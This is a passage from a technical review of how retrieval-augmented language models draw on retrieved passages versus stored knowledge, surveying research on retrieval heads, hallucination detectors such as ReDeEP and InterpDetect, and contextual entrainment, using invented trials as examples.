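In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, only about 3% to 6% of attention heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head. Between 45% and 73% scored zero. Further training on long texts or conversations left the pattern of scores largely unchanged, so models seem to acquire retrieval heads during their original training.

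The researchers tested whether the heads mattered by switching them off, which they call masking. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered every model's performance on the needle test to below 50%. Masking 50 random heads lowered it much less. One needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some retrieval heads masked, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent and plausible answer that was not in the text.

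The models also sometimes failed with no heads masked. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which carries little information. When it gave irrelevant text from elsewhere in the document, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part. This resembles taking LARKMOOR's hazard ratio from the FENWICK passage.

Wu and colleagues also asked one Mistral model questions about news articles too recent for it to have memorized. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference. On questions it could answer from memory, masking either kind had little effect.

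These tests are good evidence that a few heads do much of the verbatim copying in models of that generation. But the score does not measure other ways of using a passage. If a head helps the model paraphrase a sentence, the token it attends to differs from the token the model writes, so the head's score does not rise.

### Stored knowledge from the feed-forward layers

A detail can also come from the feed-forward layers, which researchers regard as the main store of facts learned in training. Dassen and colleagues write a feed-forward layer's update as

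$$v_{\text{ffn}} = \sigma(x W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

The weights in the first matrix detect patterns in the hidden state *x*. The function *σ* determines how strongly each pattern counts, and the weights in the second matrix add the information associated with that pattern. If the hidden state represents a question about where LARKMOOR took place, the added information might favor "Denmark".

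Attention heads and feed-forward layers add their updates to the same hidden state, so the updates can compete. The model scores each candidate token, and one extra point makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. In an invented example, two candidates start with equal scores, then attention heads add three points to 412 and feed-forward layers add two points to 400, a more typical size for a trial. The model is then about 2.7 times as likely to write 412 as 400. If the heads add only one point, 400 is about 2.7 times as likely as 412. In a real model, updates also affect each other from layer to layer.

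The roles of attention heads and feed-forward layers overlap. A feed-forward layer works on a hidden state that may already contain information from the passage, and attention heads can carry information learned in training from one position to another. Activity in either component is therefore only indirect evidence of where a detail came from.

### ReDeEP: weak copying and strong stored knowledge

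Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure both routes and use them to detect unsupported answers. Their external context score measures how closely the text that the model writes resembles the part of the passages that a head attends to. For each new token *n*, they take the 10% of passage tokens to which head *h* in layer *l* gives the most weight. They average those tokens' final hidden states and compare the average with the new token's own final hidden state:

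$$E_n^{l,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n^L}{\lVert e \rVert \, \lVert x_n^L \rVert}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j \in I} x_j^L$$

*I* is the set of selected passage tokens and *L* is the last layer. The result is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two states point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Their parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. They convert the hidden state just before and just after that layer into next-token probabilities, as if the model stopped there, and calculate the distance between the two sets:

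$$P_n^l = \text{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\text{mid},l}) \,\|\, q(x_n^l)\big)$$

The function *q* does the conversion, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Each score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

Sun and colleagues calculated the scores for Llama-2-7B on answers from *RAGTruth*, the collection with hand-marked errors. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the external context score was higher on average in sound answers than in faulty ones. In the later layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher in faulty answers. They concluded that unsupported output comes from copying too weakly and relying too much on stored knowledge. In their analysis, the heads usually attended to the right text, and the model more often failed by losing the information afterwards.

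A high parametric knowledge score does not mean that the model recalled a real fact, because a layer also raises the score when it pushes the model toward plausible filler. The researchers found that the feed-forward layers changed the prediction less when the model knew the correct answer than when it gave an unsupported one.

To test for causation, the researchers added noise to the attention of heads that tend to copy, and separately amplified the feed-forward layers most associated with errors. Both changes affected the probability of sound answers more than the same interference elsewhere in the model, which shows that these components matter for producing sound answers. The test is weaker evidence that the components caused the errors in *RAGTruth*, because the researchers disrupted good answers instead of tracing how the bad ones arose.

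To estimate how likely an answer is to be faulty, ReDeEP subtracts the external context scores from the parametric knowledge scores, using fitted weights. On *RAGTruth*, its better version would rank a faulty answer above a sound one between 75% and 82% of the time, depending on the model. The best competing method for each model scored between 71% and 81%, so the gain was small.

### What later tests confirmed and changed

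Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, repeated the analysis on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with questions about companies' financial reports. Both patterns reappeared. Faulty answers had lower external context scores for every head and higher parametric knowledge scores in the later layers. But Tan and colleagues did not find, as Sun and colleagues had, that the heads whose scores best separated sound from faulty answers tended to be copying heads. They used a measure of copying that takes less computation, which may have contributed to the difference.

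They therefore gave their detector the scores from all heads and layers and let it learn which ones mattered. They tested it on answers from Qwen3-0.6B itself and from GPT-4.1 mini. For the GPT-4.1 mini test, they ran the finished answers through Qwen and gave the detector Qwen's internal scores.

| Detector | Precision, Qwen answers | Recall, Qwen answers | F1, Qwen answers | Precision, GPT-4.1 mini answers | Recall, GPT-4.1 mini answers | F1, GPT-4.1 mini answers |
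|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 63.9% | 89.8% | 74.7% | 62.9% | 94.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 77.3% | 93.0% | 84.4% | 91.7% | 66.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 76.4% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 94.3% | 39.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B as judge | 70.3% | 20.3% | 31.5% | 78.8% | 31.3% | 44.8% |

Qwen's internal scores were far more useful than its stated judgments for detecting unsupported details, and on GPT-4.1 mini's answers they worked almost as well as GPT-5. However, more than a third of the answers InterpDetect flagged were sound. The labels also came from an automatic checker and two judge models, so the detector may have learned some of their mistakes.

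The second test also limits what we can infer from the scores about where a detail came from. Qwen's internal states reflect only how well GPT-4.1 mini's finished answer fits the passages and Qwen's own expectations, not how GPT-4.1 mini produced it. The detector worked about as well on these answers as on Qwen's own, which suggests that it mainly checks whether the passages support an answer. If a model recalled LARKMOOR's 412 patients from memory and the passage also stated the number, the external context score could still be high.

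Chen and colleagues tested ReDeEP again in 2026. On *RAGTruth*, ReDeEP used with Llama-2-7B ranked pairs of that model's own answers correctly 74.7% of the time, close to the original result, and pairs drawn from all six models' answers 73.7% of the time. On a new collection with much longer passages, the figure fell to 59.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop occurred because ReDeEP has to store the attention weights between all pairs of tokens. For 14% of the new answers, this took more memory than the graphics card had, so the researchers gave those answers a neutral score.

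Dassen and colleagues challenge ReDeEP's explanation more directly. They found that when two Llama models wrote the number of a cited source, feed-forward layers made larger updates for correct citations than for false ones. They suggest that stored knowledge can help a model confirm what it has read. They also argue that converting a middle layer's hidden state into probabilities, as the parametric knowledge score does, is unreliable. Their finding and ReDeEP's could both be right, because they measured the size of the feed-forward update instead and looked only at citation numbers. Even so, strong feed-forward activity is not by itself a sign of an unsupported detail.

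### Steering a model between the passage and its memory

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to switch models between copying and recall by altering their hidden states. They first wrote pairs of short contexts that mention the same wrong answer. For example, for a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (the correct answer is Antarctica), one context says the ridge is in the Americas, while the other mentions the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. A model tends to copy the wrong answer from the first kind of context but not from the second.

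Using 7,642 such examples covering 27 kinds of fact, they averaged the hidden states for each kind of context and took the difference:

$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}$$

They then added a multiple of this vector to a hidden state while the model answered a new question:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A positive *α* pushes the model toward treating the context as irrelevant and answering from memory, while a negative *α* pushes it toward copying. The experiments used Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B, with questions from two standard collections, PopQA and EntityQuestions. They included only questions for which a model could give both its remembered answer and the one in the context.

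The researchers could induce copying more easily than they could restore recall. Copying took an *α* of −3, compared with +30 for recall. They could induce copying by changing the hidden state at the wrong answer, at the question's subject or at the last token of the prompt, but they could restore recall only by changing it at the wrong answer. Inducing copying also did little harm to the model's fluency, while restoring recall made the output noticeably less natural.

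On PopQA, however, the push toward recall succeeded more often than the push toward copying. The push toward recall brought back Gemma's remembered answer on up to 66% of questions, while the push toward copying produced the context's answer on up to 34%. For OLMo, the figures were 25% and 15%.

The researchers' measurements suggest why the position of the change matters for recall. Changing the state at the wrong answer sharply reduced the model's attention to that word and increased its attention to the subject of the question. Changing the state at the last token came too late, because the model had already processed the context, so it copied less but did not return to the remembered answer.

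The experimental design may account for some of the asymmetry. The prompt already favored copying, since it instructed the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one and to use their own knowledge otherwise. The contexts also differed: recall meant ignoring a sentence that plainly stated the wrong answer, while copying meant using an answer that a vague sentence only mentioned. All three models are small, and the researchers did not test real search results.

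In the copying condition, the vague sentence did not support the answer that the model took from it.

### Does more copying mean fewer unsupported details?

Long and colleagues propose that models should answer largely in the passage's own words. They measure copying by finding the stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the passages. If *F* is the set of copied stretches, |*f*| is the length of one of them and |*A*| is the length of the answer, then

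$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{f \in F}|f|^2$$

Coverage is the share of the answer copied from the passage. Density gives extra weight to long copied stretches, so one copied sentence counts for more than the same number of copied words scattered through the answer.

For example, suppose that one passage reads "LARKMOOR enrolled 412 patients and had a hazard ratio for death of 0.74" and another reads "FENWICK had a hazard ratio for death of 0.81". Counting whole words, three possible sentences would score as follows:

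| Sentence in the answer | Lengths of copied stretches | Coverage | Density | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARKMOOR enrolled 412 patients in Denmark and Portugal | 4 and 1 | 0.63 | 2.1 | Only the patient count |
| LARKMOOR had a hazard ratio for death of 0.74 | 1 and 8 | 1.00 | 7.2 | Yes |
| LARKMOOR had a hazard ratio for death of 0.81 | 1 and 8 | 1.00 | 7.2 | No |

The measures pick up the added countries but, like exact match, cannot tell the true hazard ratio from the false one.

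Long and colleagues compared six models' answers to 839 questions from *RAGTruth* and found that the models that copied more had less text marked as unsupported. This is weak evidence that copying prevents errors, because there were only six models and they differ in many other ways. A more capable model might both quote more and make fewer mistakes for other reasons. The link is also partly automatic, since an answer made mostly of words from the passages has less room for additions that annotators would mark.

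Their training experiment is a better test. For each of 365 questions, they generated ordinary answers and answers that copied heavily. Some copying prompts only allowed the model to select and reorder sentences. With another, one model wrote an answer and a second prompted it to copy more, for up to five rounds. Automatic checks and a judge model then chose the best answer. Where the correct answer was known, the researchers added it to the end of the chosen response and added wrong answers to the other copied responses. Finally, they trained the model with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in a pair and less likely to produce the rejected one.

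The researchers tested three trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on FaithEval, whose passages state false answers to science questions. The models gave the passage's answer 89.3% to 92.8% of the time, compared with 68.1% to 80.2% for the best rival method on each model. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval, but the researchers did not test on those. On ConFiQA, a collection they had not trained on, their version of Llama-3-8B scored 80.9% to 86.8%, compared with 74.4% to 81.4% for the best rival that had also not trained on it.

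The researchers then trained another version with preferred answers chosen only from the ordinary ones. It did worse on all three parts of ConFiQA, so training on copied answers seems to help. But when they kept the copied answers and left out the added conclusions, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model, so much of the improvement depended on showing the model which conclusion to draw.

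Other results in the same paper show that a model can copy heavily and still miss the expected answer. CoCoLex, a rival method that favors copying as the model picks each token, reached a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50 with Llama-3-8B, while Long and colleagues' own model reached 0.84 and 10. But on FaithEval, CoCoLex's responses contained the expected answer only 17.9% of the time, compared with 37.2% for theirs. The researchers call this blind copying because the method reproduced text without selecting what was relevant.

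Copied sentences can also mislead when a model joins them. One of the prompts let models write short transitions between copied sentences. For both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, a judge model rated the answers from this prompt worse on distorted facts and false connections than answers from two ordinary prompts.

Copying helps most when a passage states the answer outright. On medical research questions where experts had readily agreed, the training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where the experts had at first disagreed, usually because the evidence was ambiguous or only implied the answer, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on those questions fell slightly.

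## How shared topic and vocabulary shift an answer

In topical priming, a passage's subject or vocabulary changes a model's answer even though the passage does not contain that answer. For example, a model in Leung and colleagues' study named the New York Stock Exchange after reading irrelevant passages that mentioned New York.

Researchers have described two mechanisms that could produce such a change. In contextual entrainment, any word that appears in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer, even if it is irrelevant. In class-based generalization, the model narrows the answer to a category, such as languages or cities, and then selects a member of that category that it associates with something in the prompt. That member may not appear in the prompt itself.

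### Words in the prompt become more likely

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named contextual entrainment and measured it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. (This is a different Niu from the first author of *RAGTruth*.) They asked simple factual questions and put one short piece of text before each. For a question about the color of mangoes on the inside, they used four types of text:

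| Type | Text before the question | Word the researchers tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The correct answer is orange, which none of these texts mentions. Without any text before the question, the models typically gave the tracked word a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Adding the text could raise that probability by a factor of 10 to 100, and it rose in every model and with every type of text. Even a single random word unrelated to the question became more likely.

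Meaning still affects the size of the rise, as false statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Before a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia". Neither statement is about Greece, so neither contradicts the right answer.

A large relative rise in a word's probability often leaves the answer unchanged. If a word goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and the model gives "orange" a probability of 90%, it will still almost always write "orange". Entrainment should matter more when no answer stands out. Suppose a model has no information about LARKMOOR's hazard ratio and gives each of the 50 two-decimal values from 0.50 to 0.99 a 2% chance. If FENWICK's 0.81 is in the prompt, its chance rises to 17% if entrainment multiplies its odds by 10, and to 67% if entrainment multiplies them by 100. These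 factors come from a different situation, because Niu and colleagues tracked single tokens that started out much less likely, and a figure like 0.81 takes several tokens.

Entrainment also differs from copying by induction heads because it can make 412 more likely before the model has repeated any of the words that precede 412 in the passage. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a passage can still change an answer when its words are shuffled.

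Related text can also help a model answer correctly. Niu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Without added context, the model favored words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russia's primary language is Russian, the model's top choices shifted to Spanish and related words. The added sentence contains no information about Argentina, but it makes clear that the completion should be an actual language. Irrelevant or random text did not help, and it slightly lowered the correct answer's score in all the models except the instruction-tuned one.

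If a user asks what LARKMOOR "found", a passage about FENWICK might help in the same way, by making the model more likely to reply with a hazard ratio, which is the right kind of answer. But if the model doesn't know LARKMOOR's hazard ratio, it would then be more likely to make one up or use FENWICK's.

### Larger models

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how entrainment changes with model size. They used seven Cerebras-GPT models, an older family ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and subtracted the score that a model gives a token without the added text from its score with the text:

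$$\Delta_t = \text{score}(t \mid \text{text, question}) - \text{score}(t \mid \text{question})$$

As before, one extra point makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to tokens whose scores do not change. The average rises for the tracked word were:

| Type of text | Example before "The capital of Germany is" | Rise, smallest model | Rise, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | 9.69 | 2.30 |
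| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant | Dolphins are mammals. | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random | Telescope. | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The counterfactual text here makes a false statement about the subject of the question, so these figures are not comparable with Niu and colleagues' results for false statements about other subjects.

Larger models were less affected by false and related statements but more affected by irrelevant and random words. Pythia, another older model family, showed the same pattern. The researchers fitted each trend with a power law, in which the rise is proportional to the number of parameters raised to an exponent. The exponent for Cerebras-GPT was −0.33 with counterfactual text and +0.22 with random words.

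An irrelevant word's score rose more in larger models when the word appeared in the prompt, and Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at ignoring such words. However, the larger models were still less likely to give the irrelevant word as their answer. With a random word in the prompt, the correct answer led that word by 5.54 points in the smallest model and 8.24 in the largest. With related text, the distracting word led the correct answer by 4.09 points in the smallest model, while the correct answer led by 4.37 in the largest. The larger models had learned the answers better in training, which more than offset the larger rise in the irrelevant word's score. A larger model would not have this advantage on a question about a trial that was not in its training data.

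### Whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models from seven families to see whether entire sentences also become more likely after they appear in a prompt. In one example, the prompt contains "Paris is part of France" and then asks which country Tokyo is in. The researchers measure how much more likely the model becomes to respond with the sentence about Paris:

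$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\Big[\log \pi(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log \pi(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\Big]$$

Here *c* is the sentence in the prompt, |*c*| is its length in tokens, *q* is the question and *π* is the model's probability for the next token. The first term measures how likely each token of the sentence is when the sentence is in the prompt, and the second measures this when the prompt contains only the question. A result of 2 means adding the sentence to the prompt makes each of its tokens about 7.4 times as likely on average.

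This score combines entrainment with ordinary copying. The model scores each token after seeing the earlier tokens of the same sentence, which is when an induction head would raise the next token's probability.

Sentences did become more likely, though slightly less so in larger models. In one test, the prompt contained an opinion on one subject, such as immigration, followed by a question about another, such as family. Entrainment fell from 3.91 in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 in the one with 32 billion. But for false statements about the subject of the question, entrainment rose slightly with model size. Kukreja and colleagues found a steep fall for such statements, but they tracked a single word in older models.

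Liu and Chu then replaced *c* in the formula with a response that the prompt does not contain. They call the result distraction, although a positive value only means that the response became more likely. This effect grew with model size. For example, when the response was a statement expressing the opposite opinion to the one in the prompt, the rise in its probability per token was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest models of four families and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest.

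The researchers suggest that larger models extract more of the prompt's topic and style, which makes other responses on the same topic more likely. But two opposing statements about immigration probably share some words, so word-level entrainment may account for part of the effect.

Training models to follow instructions made them less sensitive to the added text. When the prompt contained a true statement about another subject, base models, which lack this training, lost 13 to 49 percentage points of accuracy on factual questions. Their instruction-tuned versions lost less than 7 points, and one improved slightly. Most RAG systems use instruction-tuned models, so results from base models may overstate the problem.

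### The attention heads behind entrainment

Attention appears to account for much of the influence that misleading text has on an answer. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares Pythia models with Mamba models, which have no attention, in five pairs matched for size and training data. The Mamba models failed about as often as the Pythia models when answering from memory, but they adopted misleading information from the prompt less often.

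To find the heads responsible for entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch. They trained the switches to raise the correct answer's score above the distracting word's while turning off as few heads as possible. They did this separately for 15 kinds of fact, such as capitals and currencies, and turned off between 2.9% and 10.7% of the heads, depending on the kind.

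For capital cities, it selected 36 heads. In one test, the prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. The model ranked Abuja first, Berlin second and Moscow fourth. With the 36 heads off, Berlin fell to 53rd and Moscow to 68th. Across all the capital questions, the distracting word's average rank was 1,757 without any added text, 38 with it, and 1,290 with the text present but the heads off. Turning off the heads lowered performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation only slightly.

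Niu and colleagues found a different set of attention heads for each kind of fact and concluded that the heads are specific to a kind of fact. Liu and Chu looked for heads that several kinds share. In each of six models, they searched separately for 16 kinds of fact and kept the heads that appeared in the results of at least half of the searches, which were 2% to 4% of the model's heads.

| Heads turned off | Average sentence entrainment | Change in accuracy without added text |
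|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | None |
| Random heads, same number as the shared set | 2.01 | −4.1 points |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 points |
| Heads found for that kind of fact | 0.05 | −6.8 points |

The shared heads therefore account for about half of the effect. Turning off heads selected for one kind of fact removes nearly all of it, but does more damage to the model's ability to answer from memory.

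Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, asked the same question with 19 kinds of relation, including countries and capitals, objects and their materials, and animals and their categories. They put a true statement about one subject before a matching question about another, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept only the cases where the model originally favored the correct answer and the added statement clearly reduced its lead over the distracting word. They then measured how much of the lost lead came back when they turned off a set of heads *S*:

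$$R_S = \frac{\text{lead regained by turning off } S}{\text{lead lost to the added statement}}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery, and a higher value means the correct answer ends up further ahead than it was without the statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, 80 heads selected from a mixture of all relations gave an average recovery of 1.46. Sets of 80 heads selected for a single relation gave 1.40, even though the researchers tested each set on the relation it was selected for.

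Each of the 19 searches on a single relation found, on average, about 33 of the 80 heads from the mixed search, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Of those 80 heads, 75 appeared in at least one single-relation search, but this is weaker evidence because about 63 would have appeared if each of the 19 searches had picked 80 heads at random.

Sets selected for one relation also worked best on that relation, somewhat less well on similar ones and least well on unrelated ones. Some of the heads therefore seem to be general, while others matter more for particular kinds of fact. A general set would be more useful in RAG, where a single prompt can contain many kinds of fact. But none of these three studies turned the heads off and then tested the model on retrieved documents, so we do not yet know whether a model would copy LARKMOOR's 0.74 from the right passage as reliably with the heads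 off.

### Choosing an answer of the right kind

Entrainment raises the probability of words in the prompt, but in the test about Nigeria's capital, the model ranked Berlin second when the prompt had mentioned Germany and asked for a capital, but had not mentioned Berlin. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied such answers in *Stochastic Chameleons* and called the mechanism behind them class-based generalization.

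They put an unrelated statement before a question and compared the model's answer with the one it gave to the question alone. One statement said that Honda produces the Honda Civic, and the question asked for the original language of *A Secret*. Without the statement, Llama-3 answered French. With it, the model answered Japanese. Cheng and colleagues explain the change in three steps:

1. The question determines the class of answer, in this case a language.
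2. The model has learned several things about Honda, including its country, products and history. The class determines which of them matters, and for a language it is the country, Japan.
3. The model combines the class with that feature. A language associated with Japan is Japanese.

The prompt contains neither "Japan" nor "Japanese", so the model cannot have copied the answer. The statement about Honda triggers an association with Japan that the model learned in training. The answer therefore depends on both parametric memory and the prompt, even though the prompt does not support it.

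Other answers followed the same pattern:

| Statement before the question | Text to complete | Answer without the statement | Answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera. | The original language of *A Hunting Accident* was | English | Italian |
| Toyota Alphard, produced by Toyota. | The original language of *A Hunting Accident* was | English | Japanese |
| A statement that the Indo-Greek Kingdom followed Buddhism | Alpha Island is a part of the continent of | Alpha | Asia |

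The model can also answer correctly this way if the associated feature happens to fit the question. If the prompt contains a word of the right class, the model is more likely to copy it.

### How often the pattern appears

Cheng and colleagues paired each of about 27,600 questions with 3,900 unrelated statements, giving 106 million prompts. The statements changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers, but its accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%. They changed 48.0% of Mistral's answers, while its accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.3%.

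An evaluation that reports only accuracy would miss much of the effect of irrelevant text. Accuracy does not change when one wrong answer replaces another, and Llama-3 was wrong on more than half of the questions to begin with. A change from wrong to right can also cancel out a change from right to wrong.

To estimate how many changed answers followed the class-based pattern, the researchers looked for words that were among the model's top three choices with the statement but not among its top ten without it. Annotators examined 500 of these words and found that 81.6% reflected an identifiable feature of the statement, 84.4% belonged to the class the question called for, and 71.0% did both.

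The 71.0% figure covers words that the statement clearly promoted, including some that were only the model's second or third choice, so it is not the share of all changed answers that fit the pattern. Annotators may also see a connection between a statement and a word where none exists. To check for this, the researchers paired each of 100 statements with 100 questions calling for the same class of answer. Words associated with a statement appeared with it much more often than chance would predict, which suggests that most of the connections are real.

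The pattern was about as common in larger models. The statement led to the top answer in about 25% of prompts for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and 24% for the 70-billion-parameter version. For example, given the statement that David Hatch worked for the BBC, the larger model completed "Rudolf Lothar passed away at" with "London". However, all the models in this study were base models, and the prompts were only two short sentences long.

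### Looking for the two steps inside the model

Cheng and colleagues converted Llama-3's hidden states at each layer into next-token predictions to see how an answer developed. In one example, the top prediction was "languages" in the middle layers, "English" in later layers and "Japanese" only at the last layer. This supports the idea that the class of answer emerges before the specific answer, although Dassen and colleagues have questioned how reliable such conversions are.

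The researchers therefore also added noise to the part of the prompt containing either the statement or the question, then restored individual hidden states to see which ones brought back the original answer. Information about the question reached the end of the prompt through one set of positions and layers, and information about the statement through another. Both routes were active whichever answer the model gave. Between layers 17 and 24, the statement's information had much more influence when the model gave the statement's answer.

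In an attention knockout test, the researchers blocked the last position in the prompt from attending to the unrelated statement at layers 17 and 24. They used 1,000 prompts where the model had given an answer based on the statement, such as "Japanese", and had an answer based on the question among its top three choices. The knockout switched 465 answers to one based on the question. The probability of the statement's answer fell by an average of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points when the researchers blocked attention at two random layers instead.

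They also ran the reverse test on 1,000 cases where the model had given the answer based on the question. When they blocked attention to the question, 225 of the answers switched to one based on the statement.

These switches are good evidence that attention to the unrelated statement helps change the answers. But more than half of the answers in the first test did not switch, so the information must also travel through other layers or positions.

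### Associations in longer responses

Other researchers have studied similar effects under the name semantic leakage. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) give an example in which GPT-4o was told that a man liked yellow and said he worked as a school bus driver. They compared responses to prompts with and without a concept such as "yellow", and counted how often the response to the prompt with the concept was closer in meaning to that concept. If the concept had no effect, this would happen half the time. Across 13 models and three measures of similarity, it happened 61% to 86% of the time.

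Instruction tuning reduced the loss of accuracy in Liu and Chu's tests, but it does not reliably weaken every kind of priming. Instruction-tuned Llama models generally leaked more than their base versions. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) reports that leakage also tended to rise with size among small Qwen2.5 models, though not steadily.

A model might reasonably guess that a person's tastes are related to their job. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, removed that connection by mentioning two people. The prompt said that Henry liked koalas and then asked for Michael's favorite food. All nine models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, still gave answers closer to what the first person liked than chance would predict. In four of them, this effect was stronger with two people in the prompt than with one.

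They found a similar effect with gender stereotypes. When a prompt said only that someone had walked past something associated with women, such as a cosmetics store, models guessed that the person was female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a neutral prompt. A concept can therefore influence an answer about a person without describing that person. Similarly, details of one trial could influence an answer about another trial in a neighboring passage, but these prompts were also very short, so the effect may not carry over to longer retrieved text.

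Large recent models show priming too, at least in fiction. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without mentioning or hinting at it. No story contained the word, but a model shown two stories could often tell which one went with the secret word. It chose correctly 78% of the time for stories by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% by chance. When the secret was "lighthouse", the story was about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to check a great lens.

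Leakage disappeared in short jokes because models tended to tell the same stock joke whatever the secret was. In stories, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, but the one with 70 billion did. Holtzman and West suggest that when a model has several similarly good ways to continue, a hint from the prompt can determine which one it chooses. By that reasoning, priming should have little effect on the answer to a factual question with one well-known answer, and more on the answer to a question about an obscure trial.

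Reusing a sentence's structure may make a model more likely to reuse its words. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven base models a sentence, such as one about giving a toy to a man, followed by the start of another. The models often reused the first sentence's structure, and when they did, they also tended to repeat more of its words and meaning. The experiment does not show whether one kind of repetition caused the other. If reusing structure does lead to reusing words, a model that phrased LARKMOOR's result like the sentence about FENWICK might also be more likely to reuse FENWICK's number.

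### From short prompts to retrieved passages

Both mechanisms could explain the New York Stock Exchange answer. The question called for a stock exchange and the passages mentioned New York, which fits class-based generalization. Entrainment would also have made the words "New York" more likely, because they were in the prompt. The answer alone doesn't show how much each mechanism contributed.

In the LARKMOOR answer, the wrong hazard ratio of 0.81 could be an effect of entrainment, perhaps combined with induction heads that continued the phrase "hazard ratio for death of". The correct countries looked like recall because neither passage mentioned them. But if the LARKMOOR passage had said that a company in Copenhagen made the drug, a model with no memory of the trial could have answered "Denmark" by choosing a country associated with the company. That correct answer would not be evidence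 that the model remembered the trial.

The link between these two mechanisms and invented trial results is still an inference. The main experiments on the mechanisms used one or two short sentences, while a RAG prompt may contain many long passages. The examples of class-based generalization are mostly names, such as those of languages and places. It is unclear whether class-based generalization also affects numbers, for instance whether a passage about a successful drug can lead a model to write a low hazard ratio.

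A researcher could test this with an instruction-tuned model and invented trials, so that the model has no memory of them. Each prompt would contain ten passages of ordinary length, none stating LARKMOOR's hazard ratio, and would allow the model to reply that the documents do not give it. Nine passages would stay the same, and the tenth would vary:

| Tenth passage | What a higher rate of "0.81" would suggest |
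|---|---|
| Describes FENWICK but gives no numbers | Baseline for comparison |
| Describes a bridge and gives 0.81 as a measurement | The number's presence is enough |
| Describes FENWICK and gives 0.81 as a dose in milligrams | A shared topic adds to the effect, if the rate is higher than with the bridge |
| Describes FENWICK and gives 0.81 as its hazard ratio | The right kind of number adds more, if the rate is higher than with the dose |

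Repeating the test with other numbers would show whether 0.81 was a special case. Turning off the shared entrainment heads would show whether they contribute to the errors, as long as the model could still copy the correct hazard ratio from a passage that stated it.

To test class-based generalization, the researcher could ask where the LARKMOOR trial took place and give the model a passage that names the drug's manufacturer but not the trial's location. Half of the prompts would place the company in Copenhagen and half in Osaka. If the model answered "Denmark" for the first half and "Japan" for the second, the manufacturer's location would be the cause. A third version could move the same company to the FENWICK passage, which would show whether the model also infers one trial's country from a detail about another trial.

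## What models do when passages fit the topic but lack the answer

Suppose a user asks for LARKMOOR's hazard ratio and the search returns only the FENWICK passage. The model can reply that the documents don't give the figure, or it can recall the figure from training. It can also borrow FENWICK's 0.81 or make up a number. Entrainment and class-based generalization could lead to either mistake.

### Why search returns such passages

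Most retrievers rank passages by how similar they are to the question. In the usual method, which Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, describe, a neural network converts the question *q* and each passage *d* into lists of numbers called embeddings. The retriever then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

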